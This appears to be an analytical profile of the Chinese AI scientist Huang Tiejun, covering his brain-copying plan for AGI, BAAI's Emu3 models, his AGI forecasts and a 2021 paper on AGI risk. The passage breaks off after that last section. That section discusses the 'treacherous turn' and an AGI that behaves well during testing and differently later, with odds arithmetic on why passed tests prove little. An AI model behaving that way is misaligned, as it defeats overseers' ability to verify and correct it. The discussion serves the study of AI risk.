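# Huang Tiejun: from building AGI by copying the brain to warning that superhuman AI may escape control

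## Huang's career and his plan to build AGI by copying the brain, 2015–2019

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at Peking University. He took a doctorate in pattern recognition in 1998 and worked for years on compressing video and getting machines to recognise what is in images. He later studied how nerve cells encode what the eye sees. In May 2017 he was head of the university's computer science department. *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), on the events site 活动家, listed him under that title for a panel on whether deep learning and big data could lead to general AI.

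Outside the university, Huang is known for leading the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. His title was dean, which some translators render as president. He was still dean in March 2023, according to Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), and has since become chairman. He told the Beijing News that BAAI's job is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do," according to a summary of the interview in Peking University Brain-inspired Lab's *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

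Huang's early plan for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can do) rests on a difference between artificial and biological neural networks. An artificial neural network is usually software. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes on one number, and training adjusts those multipliers. In a biological neural network, living cells send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses, and the timing of the spikes carries information. A spiking neural network is an artificial network that also uses timed pulses.

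### The "super brain" essay of 2015

In January 2015 Huang argued in an essay in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* that humans could build a "super brain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to the English summary in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter survey of three Chinese researchers, he saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain in hardware or in simulation.

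Huang gave clearer reasons for "no barrier" four years later in a review, *Brain-like Machine*. Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) wrote that the human brain, with something like 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, is still a physical structure of limited complexity, and that they knew of no technical obstacle to analysing its cells and synapses that experimenters could not overcome. Few people in the field would dispute this. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype, had accepted the same point in 2015. "Carbon isn't magical," wrote Marcus (2015) in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, and he suspected silicon would do just fine, though he thought nobody was close. Huang's case therefore depends mainly on his method, because the claim that a machine brain is possible in principle settles rather little.

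Huang gave several reasons for thinking that a machine copied from the human brain would then surpass it. Electronic devices switch faster than cells, and sensors can outperform human sense organs. The data available for machine learning keeps growing. A machine can also run without rest or death, cooperate with others at any scale, and repeatedly improve its own design. None of these advantages requires a smarter kind of thinking than the human kind, so even a copy of a human brain could surpass people by running a thousand times faster.

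He was hopeful about the result. He expected a super brain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and imagined humanity overcoming its bodily limits and joining in the machine's further evolution. He also acknowledged that he might be too optimistic, and wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." He expressed this doubt only briefly in the essay, but he did so three years before BAAI was founded, when his whole programme was still copying the brain.

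### Build first, understand later

Huang laid out the method most fully in a 2017 paper in English on what he called the neurocomputer, a machine made of artificial neurons and synapses wired like a biological brain. He argued that AGI could be built without first understanding the principles of intelligence, a precondition he thought most AI researchers assumed. He accepted that precondition for narrow abilities. Arithmetic, symbolic logic and the play of AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten the world's best players, all came from people who understood the task well enough to design for it. But explaining how a brain produces a mind is among the hardest problems in science, and he thought that requiring this explanation before building AGI replaced a hard engineering problem with a harder scientific one. In the 2019 review, he and his co-authors described this mistake with a Chinese idiom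 for putting the root where the branches should be.

The alternative depends on separating the brain's structure from its function. Structure here is mainly the network of the cortex: which cells there are, how each responds to its inputs, and what connects to what. Function means intelligence and consciousness. Function is the goal, but it arises from structure, which is also the level that microscopes and electrodes can reach. The 2019 review therefore proposes imitating the brain's structure first, then obtaining brain-like function by training, and understanding the brain last. It says the finished machine should speed up that understanding, since a machine can be opened and probed in ways a person cannot. The stated goal also goes beyond AGI in the plain sense, because the review describes the engineering challenge as building a humanlike machine with self-awareness.

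The 2017 paper calls this approach imitationalism and presents it as old engineering practice. Its standard example is the first aeroplane, which flew before anyone had a full theory of flight. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2016) had earlier used the name "imitationism" in *Research on multimedia technology 2015*. *Research on multimedia technology 2015* placed it alongside the established schools of AI and summarised it as imitating the brain in structure, approximating it in devices and surpassing it in intelligence.

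The plan has three stages. First, neuroscientists map the brain, down to the types of neuron, the behaviour of synapses and the connections between them. Second, engineers build hardware to match that map, using neuromorphic devices, which are electronic parts that physically behave like neurons and synapses. Third, the machine gets sensors and a body and learns its abilities by interacting with its surroundings, without anyone programming them in. For this stage, Huang could point to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a machine like a child's brain and then educate it.

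Huang and colleagues cite deep learning, the training of artificial networks with many layers, as evidence that a system can be built first and explained later. It was the best support for that approach, although Huang wanted to go beyond deep learning. By then it had transformed speech and image recognition. Designers chose a network's structure and trained it, and nobody could say in detail why the result worked. The example does support building without a theory of the finished system. But Huang and colleagues also needed to show that the structure to build has to be the brain's, and deep learning does not show that. It could as easily be taken as evidence that a much cruder network will do.

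The aeroplane is also mixed evidence for copying nature. The Wright brothers copied birds selectively, guided by a partial theory of flight. They learned from birds how to steer by twisting the wings, but they left out feathers and flapping, and they built a wind tunnel to measure which wing shapes gave lift.

### Why ordinary networks looked too simple

Huang needed a reason to reject the cruder network, and the 2019 review supplies three.

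The standard artificial neuron derives from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated the neuron as an all-or-nothing logical switch. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe real neurons much more closely. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published these differential equations in 1952 after measuring how voltage changes in a nerve fibre.

The brain is also far larger and more varied than the networks of the time, with hundreds of cell types and thousands of synapses on each neuron. Huang and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time, even with simplified neurons, would take about 100 machines like Sunway TaihuLight, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

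Their remaining criticism was that the artificial networks of 2019 handled time in a rudimentary way. Biological networks are spiking networks, which process information through the changing pattern of pulses.

A compromise between the 1943 switch and the full biology is the integrate-and-fire neuron, which most large simulations use. It treats the cell membrane as a leaky capacitor. If u is the voltage across the membrane, u_rest its resting value, R the resistance, I(t) the incoming current and τ a constant that sets how quickly the charge leaks away, then

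τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Input pushes the voltage u up, and the leak pulls it back towards rest. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and u drops to a reset value. The model keeps the timing of spikes but omits nearly everything else about the cell, including the shape of its branches and the chemistry of its synapses.

The review also suggests, more boldly, that a brain-like machine might exceed the limits of the Turing machine, the abstract device that defines what any ordinary computer can calculate. The theorist Wolfgang Maass proved that a finite spiking network can imitate any Turing machine, so spiking networks are at least as powerful. The claim that they might be more powerful is less certain and rests on how his construction stores data. It encodes a string of binary digits b₁, b₂, b₃, … in the time lag between two oscillating neurons, as a sum of terms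 bᵢ · 2⁻ⁱ⁻ᶜ, where c is a constant that keeps the lag within one cycle. A single operation on the lag can then change the entire string, which no Turing machine can do.

But every further digit halves the difference in timing that the network must detect. With a cycle of ten milliseconds, fifty digits require a precision finer than ten billionths of a billionth of a second, while a single spike lasts one or two milliseconds. The same review describes the true randomness of neuromorphic devices as a useful resource, but random jitter would wipe out the later digits. Huang and colleagues left the question open. It matters to the plan for AGI only if human intelligence itself exceeds what a Turing machine can do. They leaned toward thinking it does, because people grasp limits, for example that an endless series of fractions can add up to exactly 1. That is weak evidence, since a computer can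 prove the same fact by manipulating symbols.

### One machine in numbers

The machine the review examines most closely is SpiNNaker, which Steve Furber, one of the designers of the ARM processor, built with his team at the University of Manchester. It uses small conventional processors. Eighteen processor cores sit on a chip, 48 chips on a board, 24 boards in a rack, five racks in a cabinet, and there are ten cabinets:

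18 × 48 × 24 × 5 × 10 = 1,036,800 cores

Each SpiNNaker core can simulate 1,000 to 10,000 simple integrate-and-fire neurons in real time, so the full machine could in theory simulate about 1 to 10 billion. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons by the review's count, so a network that size would need 10 to 100 such machines. These estimates assume the simplest neuron model, and the machine could simulate far fewer Hodgkin–Huxley neurons.

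Huang and his co-authors were interested in the wiring. A neuron sends each spike to thousands of others. Conventional supercomputers are good at moving large blocks of data between two points but bad at this. In SpiNNaker, a spike is a packet of as little as 40 bits, which holds the address of the neuron that fired but no list of destinations. Each chip's router looks up that address in a table and copies the packet towards the neighbouring chips, or cores on its own chip, that the table specifies. If the router finds no entry, it passes the packet straight on. This lets one short message reach thousands of targets with far fewer physical wires than a brain has.

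Huang and colleagues did not consider SpiNNaker a neurocomputer, since it still runs software on ordinary chips. BrainScaleS, a machine at Heidelberg University, was closer to the idea. Its analogue circuits behave like neurons and run about 10,000 times faster than biology. In 2016 it had 20 silicon wafers carrying 4 million neurons. According to the review, even the smaller version planned for 2022, with 500 wafers, would simulate 500 million neurons at once and be fast enough to simulate a human brain in real time. At the 2016 density, however, 500 wafers would hold only 100 million neurons. And its speed would make up for its size only if the machine could save the state of one batch of neurons, load the next and keep all the messages between them in order, which would be difficult for analogue circuits.

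### Which details matter

A map of the brain doesn't show which features a machine needs to copy. Integrate-and-fire models of neurons leave out almost everything, and Hodgkin–Huxley models still leave out a lot. A more detailed simulation could add proteins, hormones and the support cells that surround neurons. The 2019 review says only that the machine should show brain-like function once the simulation is accurate to within "a certain range". It doesn't specify that range, and it is hard to see how anyone could without some theory of which features produce the brain's function. This seems to me the weakest part of the plan, because Huang left understanding the brain until the end, yet choosing what to copy requires some of that understanding at the start.

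Biology offers evidence for and against Huang's view. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986. For decades afterwards, modellers could not derive the worm's behaviour from the diagram, because it did not show how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. Work on the fruit fly gives Huang's view more support. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's whole central brain with simple integrate-and-fire neurons, using the wiring map and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The model correctly identified many of the neurons that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. So a crude copy of the structure is enough for some reflex-like circuits, but reproducing the learning, memory and planning that AGI needs is much further off.

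Huang's own laboratory tried the method on the eye. In 2015 and 2016 the Peking University group modelled the cells and circuits of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision in the primate retina, and by early 2018 it had built a chip that encodes light as spikes in a similar way. Cells in a primate retina fire at most tens of times a second on average, while the chip fires up to 40,000 times a second and can read lettering on a fast-spinning blade. The chip is a small-scale example of the 2015 argument, since it copies a biological design in faster material and runs faster than the original. The retina is a favourable case, though, because its input is light, its job is known, and the engineers could tell whether the copy worked.

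Even a faithful copy of the brain would not necessarily have an adult's abilities. A newborn's brain already has the structure but can do very little, which is why the plan ends with training. Training is the vaguest of the plan's three stages. A child learns with drives, pains and attachments that come from its body and its parents. A neurocomputer would need some substitute for these, and the choice of substitute would shape the machine's goals.

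### The dispute over whether to try

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, objected to the goal itself. In the first 2018 issue of the China Computer Federation's magazine, he argued that mainstream AI research was not heading towards strong AI (roughly, AGI and anything beyond it) and that serious researchers should not pursue it even if it were possible. Huang replied in the next issue, under the English title "Different views on artificial general intelligence".

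Copying the brain answers Zhou's technical argument, because it does not depend on mainstream methods developing into AGI by themselves. But it makes his moral argument harder to answer. If understanding comes only after the machine is built, success means creating a machine with humanlike or greater abilities that its builders cannot yet explain.

Chinese opinion, as far as it was measured, was closer to Huang's. Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires between May and July 2021. Huang took part in early discussions of the survey and helped circulate it. About 77 per cent of respondents said strong AI should be developed, and 68 per cent said it would pose an existential risk to humanity. Among the 63 respondents with honours from BAAI or the main Chinese professional societies, the figures were 79 and 72 per cent. The questionnaire spread partly through WeChat groups, so the sample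 is not representative. Still, many respondents must have given both answers, and Huang's mixture of ambition and unease in 2015 looks ordinary beside theirs.

The honoured group was much more cautious about the near future. When asked what level of animal an autonomous AI could match by 2030, 21 per cent of its members chose the fruit fly, 16 per cent the rat, and under 5 per cent the human.

### Brain maps and brain-like machines by 2025

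Huang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a detailed map of the human brain's network could be finished within 20 years, or by about 2039. They based this estimate partly on a 2016 international workshop whose participants hoped to analyse the brains of the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset within ten years.

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 the American MICrONS programme, which the review mentions as newly begun in 2016, published its map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. That sample contains roughly half a billion synapses but is only one part in several hundred of a mouse brain. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so the forecast now depends on imaging and automated tracing getting faster by several orders of magnitude in the years that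 remain. Such a speed-up is not absurd, given how quickly software has taken over the tracing, but the maps published by 2025 were well short of the pace the workshop had hoped for.

Hardware has grown more steadily. Some time after 2021, the president of Zhejiang University wrote in Huanqiu that the largest brain-like computers had hundreds of millions of neurons, compared with about 100 million in a mouse and 60 to 100 billion in a person. In August 2025 the university announced a machine with more than 2 billion neurons, about 2 per cent of a human brain by the 2019 review's count. SpiNNaker's nominal capacity was already in that range in 2018.

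He added that scientists know a fair amount about how neurons encode, pass on and store signals, but not how those signals give rise to perception, emotion, decisions or language. Huang had designed his plan to go ahead without that knowledge, but it did need a map of the brain. By the time the map of the fly's brain was complete, BAAI had put its main effort into large models, which do not need such a map.

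## BAAI's turn to large models and Huang's claim that the path to AGI is found

In 2021 BAAI released its first large models, very large neural networks trained on broad data, under the name Wudao (悟道, roughly "enlightenment"). According to SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, Wudao 1.0 came out on 20 March as a family of models for Chinese text, mixed text and images, cognition and protein prediction. Wudao 2.0 followed on 1 June with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hua (2021) reported in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* that this was a world record and ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

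The comparison with GPT-3 overstates the gap. Wudao 2.0 used a mixture-of-experts design, in which a network contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of input through only a few of them. GPT-3 used all its parameters for every piece. Wudao therefore had ten times as many parameters to store, but did far less than ten times as much computing per word.

According to Tsinghua University, its professor Tang Jie led the project. Feng, who covered the launch for the *South China Morning Post*, reported that more than 100 scientists were involved. As dean, Huang described large models mainly as infrastructure. Huanqiu quoted him calling them an "implicit knowledge base" that gathers the essence of big data, and a bridge between AI research and industry. But Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, linked them to AGI at the June launch. Hua quoted him as saying that large models plus large computing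 power were "a feasible path" to it. In 2026, Huang made the much stronger claim that the path to AGI had been found.

Work on the brain continued alongside the work on large models. In December 2024, almost ten years after the "super brain" essay, Mengdi Zhao, Huang and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a simulated roundworm, in *Nature Computational Science*. It has detailed models of only 136 of the animal's 302 neurons, along with a soft body with muscles and surroundings to move through. The wiring diagram doesn't include connection strengths, so the team adjusted them until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings from live worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. Huang's university group also kept publishing on spiking networks, including a 2021 method for training networks more than 100 layers deep.

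### How Emu3 turns everything into tokens

The model behind Huang's later claims is Emu3. BAAI launched it on 21 October 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024). *Nature* published the work in February 2026 as "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models". The preprint, *Emu3* (2024), lists Huang as one of three senior leads.

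At the time, most systems that generated images used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Most systems that answered questions about images attached a separate image encoder to a language model. BAAI's team wanted a single method for both tasks and chose the one language models already used. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from those before it.

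Emu3 represents images with a visual vocabulary. A separate network, the tokenizer, compresses an image into a grid of numerical descriptions and replaces each with the nearest of 32,768 entries in a fixed codebook. Each resulting token stands for an area of about 8 by 8 pixels, so a 512 by 512 image becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. In video, the same number of tokens covers four frames. Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, a token takes 15 bits, and the whole image takes about 7.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. A decoder can turn the tokens back into a picture, with some loss of detail.

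A single Transformer with 8 billion parameters then handles the mixed sequence. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. In each of its layers, every token compares itself with the earlier ones and draws information from those that matter most to it. Training minimises

loss = −Σ wₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The weight wₜ is 1 for text and 0.5 for visual tokens, which would otherwise dominate because there are so many of them. If the caption comes before the image, the model learns to draw. If the caption comes after it, the model learns to describe.

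Robot movements need extra processing to become tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Emu3's trained parameters in *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, a separate project that included BAAI researchers. They took short runs of an arm's movements, typically ten steps, rewrote each as a sum of slow and fast waves (a discrete cosine transform), and turned the strengths of those waves into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. The robot's sequence begins with an instruction and then alternates between camera images and actions, so choosing a movement also means predicting the next token.

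### Results in pictures, video and robotics

| Test | Emu3 | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that match the prompt (GenEval, 0 to 1) | 0.66 | SDXL 0.55; DALL-E 3 0.67; Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
| Video from text (VBench, out of 100) | 80.96 | Open-Sora 1.2 79.76; Kling 81.85; Gen-3 82.32 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench, out of 1,000) | 687 | LLaVA-1.6 532 |
| General questions about images (MMBench, out of 100) | 58.5 | LLaVA-1.6 67.4 |
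| Robot instructions completed in a row, unfamiliar setting (CALVIN, out of 5) | 4.41, as adapted by Wang and colleagues | Seer-Large 4.28; RoboVLMs 4.25 |

These scores put Emu3 among good specialised systems of 2024, though behind the best of them in pictures and video. Its lead over SDXL is partly due to GPT-4V having expanded the short GenEval prompts for Emu3 but not for SDXL. But people who compared the pictures also preferred Emu3 to SDXL, and rated it level with DALL-E 3. The team fine-tuned the model separately for making images and for answering questions about them, so the two versions share only the architecture and the first stage of training.

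CALVIN is a simulation in which a robot arm must carry out five plain-language instructions in a row, such as opening a drawer or moving a block. The score is the average number it completes before failing. Wang and colleagues' model scored 4.63 when the training data included the test environment.

The paper's most informative result comes from removing parts of the training. A version that learned only to predict actions scored 1.46. When it first learned to predict what would happen next in 622,000 robot videos, with no record of the robot's commands, it scored 4.61. Predicting future images during the final training, without that extra stage, gave 4.42. Learning to predict what the camera will see therefore accounted for most of the improvement, which is good evidence for Huang's general idea. The result fits less well with his 2026 remark that some other approaches need additional video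 training and Emu3's does not. The method can do without a separate video stage, but it does poorly if it never learns to predict images.

BAAI's larger successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), has 34.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Much of the data came from about 63 million internet videos, or roughly 790 years of footage. The first and largest stage of training was next-token prediction, and the team added other methods where that was slow or insufficient. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of correct guesses about the next token. They also trained the model to fill in all of an image's tokens in parallel, using a discrete form of diffusion, which cut the time to generate an image from 512 seconds to 22 with almost no loss of quality. A separate diffusion model turns Emu3.5's key frames into continuous video.

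### What Huang claimed in 2026

After the *Nature* paper appeared, Huang gave an interview to the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual, available in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He said the decisive turn in AI came in 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT. He argued that people had designed the intelligence in their machines until then, and that afterwards they had a method that let intelligence emerge from data, which he compared to the evolution of life.

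The date slightly oversimplifies the history. Image recognition systems had been learning from data for years by then, and Huang's 2019 review used deep learning as its example of systems that work before anyone can explain them. But unlike those systems, the first GPT had a single training task on raw text that prepared one network for many uses.

Huang thinks that predicting what comes next captures what intelligence is. He says every intelligent system "uses the past to infer the future". An animal does this when it decides whether to flee, and an economist does it when using old figures to estimate new ones. He compares the Transformer to DNA, which gives an organism its structure, and data to the environment that puts pressure on the organism. Training adjusts the network's parameters after each wrong prediction until the network has learned the patterns behind the data. His example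 is the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, where predicting what comes next requires tracking relations between characters across dozens of chapters.

Huang's argument is persuasive about learning but much less so about action, because he treats predicting well and choosing well as one ability. An animal that predicts a predator's path still has to want to live if it is to escape it. A model trained on human writing learns what people would write next, which isn't always the best thing to do.

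Huang also rejected the idea that scaling, improvement through more data, parameters and computing power, is near its end. He said that only language data is running out, and that models have hardly begun to learn from the hardness of concrete, the behaviour of molecules or the results of scientific experiments. In his view, the world's complexity is infinite. Emu3.5 gives him some support, since its errors on unfamiliar tasks kept falling as training used more computing power. But even if the world's complexity is infinite, data about it may be expensive to collect and the returns from scaling may shrink. *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding* (zhangxinyue, 2026) summarises BAAI's own trends report of January 2026, which pointed to synthetic data as a response to the cost and scarcity of real data for robots and self-driving cars.

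His best-known claim was that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent." He was using AGI to mean the ability to do a wide variety of tasks as people do. If AGI requires self-awareness, he said, it has not arrived, or the question is at least open. He attributed that stricter meaning to the people who coined the term in the 1990s, but this appears to be a mistake, because Mark Gubrud, who used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, wrote that such systems did not have to be conscious. The stricter meaning is closer to Huang's own earlier goal. In his 2019 review, he set out to build a humanlike machine with self-awareness by copying the brain, so his 2026 claim concerns an easier goal.

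He cited as evidence the breadth of what current models can do and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen supports his point about the test. Judges in five-minute chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Yet he also told his interviewer that any finite measurement shows only a small part of intelligence, which makes it hard to say how general a system must be before it counts as AGI.

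### The same rule with a different structure

Much of this repeats Huang's 2017 argument. He still held that people should build intelligence first and explain it later, and used the aeroplane as proof. When the interviewer suggested that a system nobody can explain isn't truly general intelligence, he called this "a typical bookish mindset." He also quoted a line from the Confucian *Great Learning* about knowing what should come first. The words just before that line are about roots and branches, the image behind the idiom in his 2019 review.

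In 2017, Huang thought AGI had to be built on the brain's structure, but in 2026 he favored the Transformer, a human invention. The brain had a great advantage as a blueprint because it is known to produce general intelligence. The Transformer had no such guarantee, so Huang's case for it depends on its results.

Those results also count against part of his earlier reasoning. The 2019 review criticized ordinary networks for their crude neurons and poor handling of time. A Transformer has equally crude units and no spikes. If it has AGI in the plain sense, as Huang now says, then AGI in that sense does not require the missing biology. He could still hold that a self-aware machine needs more of the brain's detail.

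In the interview, Huang said of the belief that theory must come before building, "I used to think that way myself," and added that he had eventually freed himself from it. Large models cannot have changed his mind about this, because his 2017 paper had already rejected the belief at length. He may have been recalling his training in the 1990s. He did give up a different precondition, a finished map of the brain, since BAAI could start training Emu3 with the data and computers it had. In May 2025, according to Peking University's summary, he told the Beijing News that technology advances through material support and repeated trial and error.

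### The dispute over the only route

The Intellectual's interviewer said Huang had called next-token prediction the only path to AGI, and Huang did not object. Huang himself called it "the only universal path capable of handling all modalities", meaning all types of data. He also said that its extension to every type of data was a belief BAAI still had to test. The interview's English title, "The Path to AGI Has Been Found", omits this caution.

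Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, had attacked the method at BAAI's own conference in June 2023. The transcript in PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) gives his central argument as a formula. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that these errors are independent. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

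P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun concluded that researchers had to redesign the systems.

The mathematics is sound, but the argument wrongly assumes that errors are independent and that a model cannot detect and correct a bad step. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning, checks its work and changes course. It solved about 80 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, and later models have done much better. These models still generate one token at a time, so sequential generation was not the fatal flaw LeCun described. But R1 owed its skill largely to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its success therefore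 supports Huang if "the autoregressive route" means how a model produces its output, but counts against him if it means that predicting data is all the training a model needs.

LeCun also objected that models trained only on text learn nothing about the physical world. Huang largely agrees with him about the problem but favors a different remedy. LeCun had found that networks trained to predict video produced a blurry average of all possible futures. He proposed a world model that predicts an abstract description of the next state and leaves out the unpredictable detail. A planner would use it to compare possible actions before taking one. Emu3 avoids the blur by giving each possible visual token a probability and then picking one, which produces a single sharp future, but it still has to use computation on every patch of the picture. LeCun admitted in 2023 that nobody had built his full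 design. In June 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 achieved a narrow success using part of that design rather than Huang's approach. It learned from over a million hours of video and then planned simple pick-and-place movements after training on only 62 hours of robot data.

Huang's claim that diffusion suits images but cannot capture the deep relations between words has held up less well. A year before he made it, Shen Nie and colleagues at Renmin University in Beijing had released LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on many tests. In robotics, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Diffusion VLA*, put text, images and actions into shared tokens, as Emu3 does, but refined them together by diffusion. They reported the best results to date on the CALVIN benchmark, and their model ran four times faster than autoregressive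 methods. Shared tokens may therefore matter more than predicting them in order. But *LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, still applies next-token prediction to a common set of discrete tokens for all its types of data, as Huang expected companies to do once BAAI had tried the idea.

Song-Chun Zhu, who heads a rival Beijing institute for general AI, makes a broader objection. In an interview that CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* summarises, he argued that China should not follow the American focus on language models that need vast amounts of data and computing power. He wanted it to pursue several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data". Huang's answer to critics of scaling is to find more kinds of data, which doesn't address Zhu's point. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a large model needs, and Huang doesn't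 explain in the 2026 interview how next-token prediction would close that gap.

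## Huang's AGI forecasts and his warnings about control

In 2026 Huang said that AGI had partly arrived. Two years earlier, he had expected it to take about another 20 years for AI to be able to do anything people can do. The two statements differ mostly because he changed what he counted as AGI.

| Year | What Huang expected | What he counted as success | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | An answer to whether machines can surpass people | A machine more intelligent than the human brain | 2025 |
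| 2015 | AGI on analogue hardware | A match for the human brain | About 2045 |
| 2019 | A map of the human brain, leading to a neurocomputer that goes beyond it | A humanlike machine with self-awareness | About 2039 |
| 2021, with six co-authors | Analysis of the brain detailed enough to design a neurocomputer | AGI with consciousness and values | About 2041 |
| 2024 | AI that perceives the world as people do, can do anything they can, and is far faster | Abilities and speed | About 2044 |
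| 2026 | AGI "to a certain extent" | A wide variety of tasks, without self-awareness | Already here |
| June 2026 | Robots at human level in daily work | Everyday physical tasks | 2028 or 2029 |

The 2015 and 2024 forecasts come from *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The robot forecast comes from *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), an interview in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

Between 2015 and 2024, Huang's forecast date for AGI stayed between 2039 and 2045, while BAAI switched its main effort from copying the brain to building large models. His forecast therefore probably rested on a general sense of how fast technology improves rather than on the milestones of either method. His definition of AGI changed much more. He required self-awareness in 2019, only abilities and speed in 2024, and only breadth in 2026.

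By 2025, the deadline for an answer, machines had passed most people at many kinds of mathematics and programming, but researchers still disagreed about whether they could surpass people overall. By late 2026 general-purpose models could do long stretches of programming, mathematical research and office work at or above the level of trained professionals, so the timing Huang gave in 2015 looks good. He had expected progress to come from both copying the brain and the growing supply of data, but nearly all of it came from the data.

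His 2024 forecast now looks too cautious for work on a computer, but physical work is further behind. In June 2026 he said that robots' internal models of the world were still at an early stage, and that robots had yet to master physical common sense or keep their energy use down. He still expected them to reach human level in daily work in two or three years. That is narrower than "anything humans can do", but if it happens, much of the physical half of his 2024 forecast will come true about 15 years early.

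Other speakers at BAAI's conferences gave widely differing dates for when machines would surpass people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in June 2023 that AGI would surpass human experts in almost every field within ten years, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023). In June 2026 the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said he expected machine intelligence to surpass people and run the world by 2050, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026).

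### The 2021 paper on the risks of AGI

Huang's fullest discussion of what could go wrong with AGI is in a paper from 2021, the year BAAI released its first large models. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was written as part of a strategy project funded by the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Huang is the sixth of seven authors, and the last is Gao Wen, a senior computer scientist at Peking University. Both men sat on a committee that advised the government on AI strategy. Because the paper was written jointly, any particular sentence may not be Huang's.

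The group still considered the neurocomputer one of the basic routes to AGI, and used it to illustrate the danger of systems that nobody can interpret. If a neurocomputer diagnosed patients, doctors could count how often it was right, but they could not tell which facts it had relied on or whether noise in its electrical pulses had changed the result.

Unreliable algorithms and hardware, which engineers have dealt with for decades, are another source of risk. The paper's examples are a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for its hardware, and a Wall Street crash that began with a false assumption in trading software.

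Liu and colleagues called the danger specific to AGI the uncontrollability of consciousness. People can shape the initial system, but once it sets the rules for its own development, it may improve faster than they can follow, with each improvement speeding up the next. Tying this danger to consciousness weakens the argument, because a system that feels nothing can still resist correction if it has a goal and can plan. The argument is stronger if "consciousness" here covers a system's awareness of its own situation and its capacity to scheme, as the newsletter survey of Chinese scientists suggests.

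Liu and colleagues took the phrase "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak, because people could still shut it down, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. The 2021 paper uses the phrase more loosely, for the point when a conscious AI surpasses people in every ability and may stop obeying.

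Bostrom's original idea is clearer in the paper's section on behaviour. In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party (the principal, such as an employer) relies on another (the agent, such as an employee) that has its own interests. Liu and colleagues treated people as the principal and AGI as the agent, except that AGI could work out one strategy for the testing period and another for later. People then could not reliably predict its later behaviour from watching it in early tests.

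A little probability shows how much this matters. After a system passes a test,

new odds that it is trustworthy = old odds × P(pass | trustworthy) / P(pass | deceptive)

If a trustworthy system always passes a test and a deceptive one passes 95 per cent of the time, one pass raises the chance that a system is trustworthy from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. Fifty passes would raise it to 93 per cent, provided that a deceptive system had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each time. A system that recognises tests does not fail them at random, so fifty passes may be little better as evidence than one. The argument applies only to systems that can tell a test from real use and plan around the difference, and testing works for simpler systems as it does for other machines.

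### Remedies that depend on good behaviour

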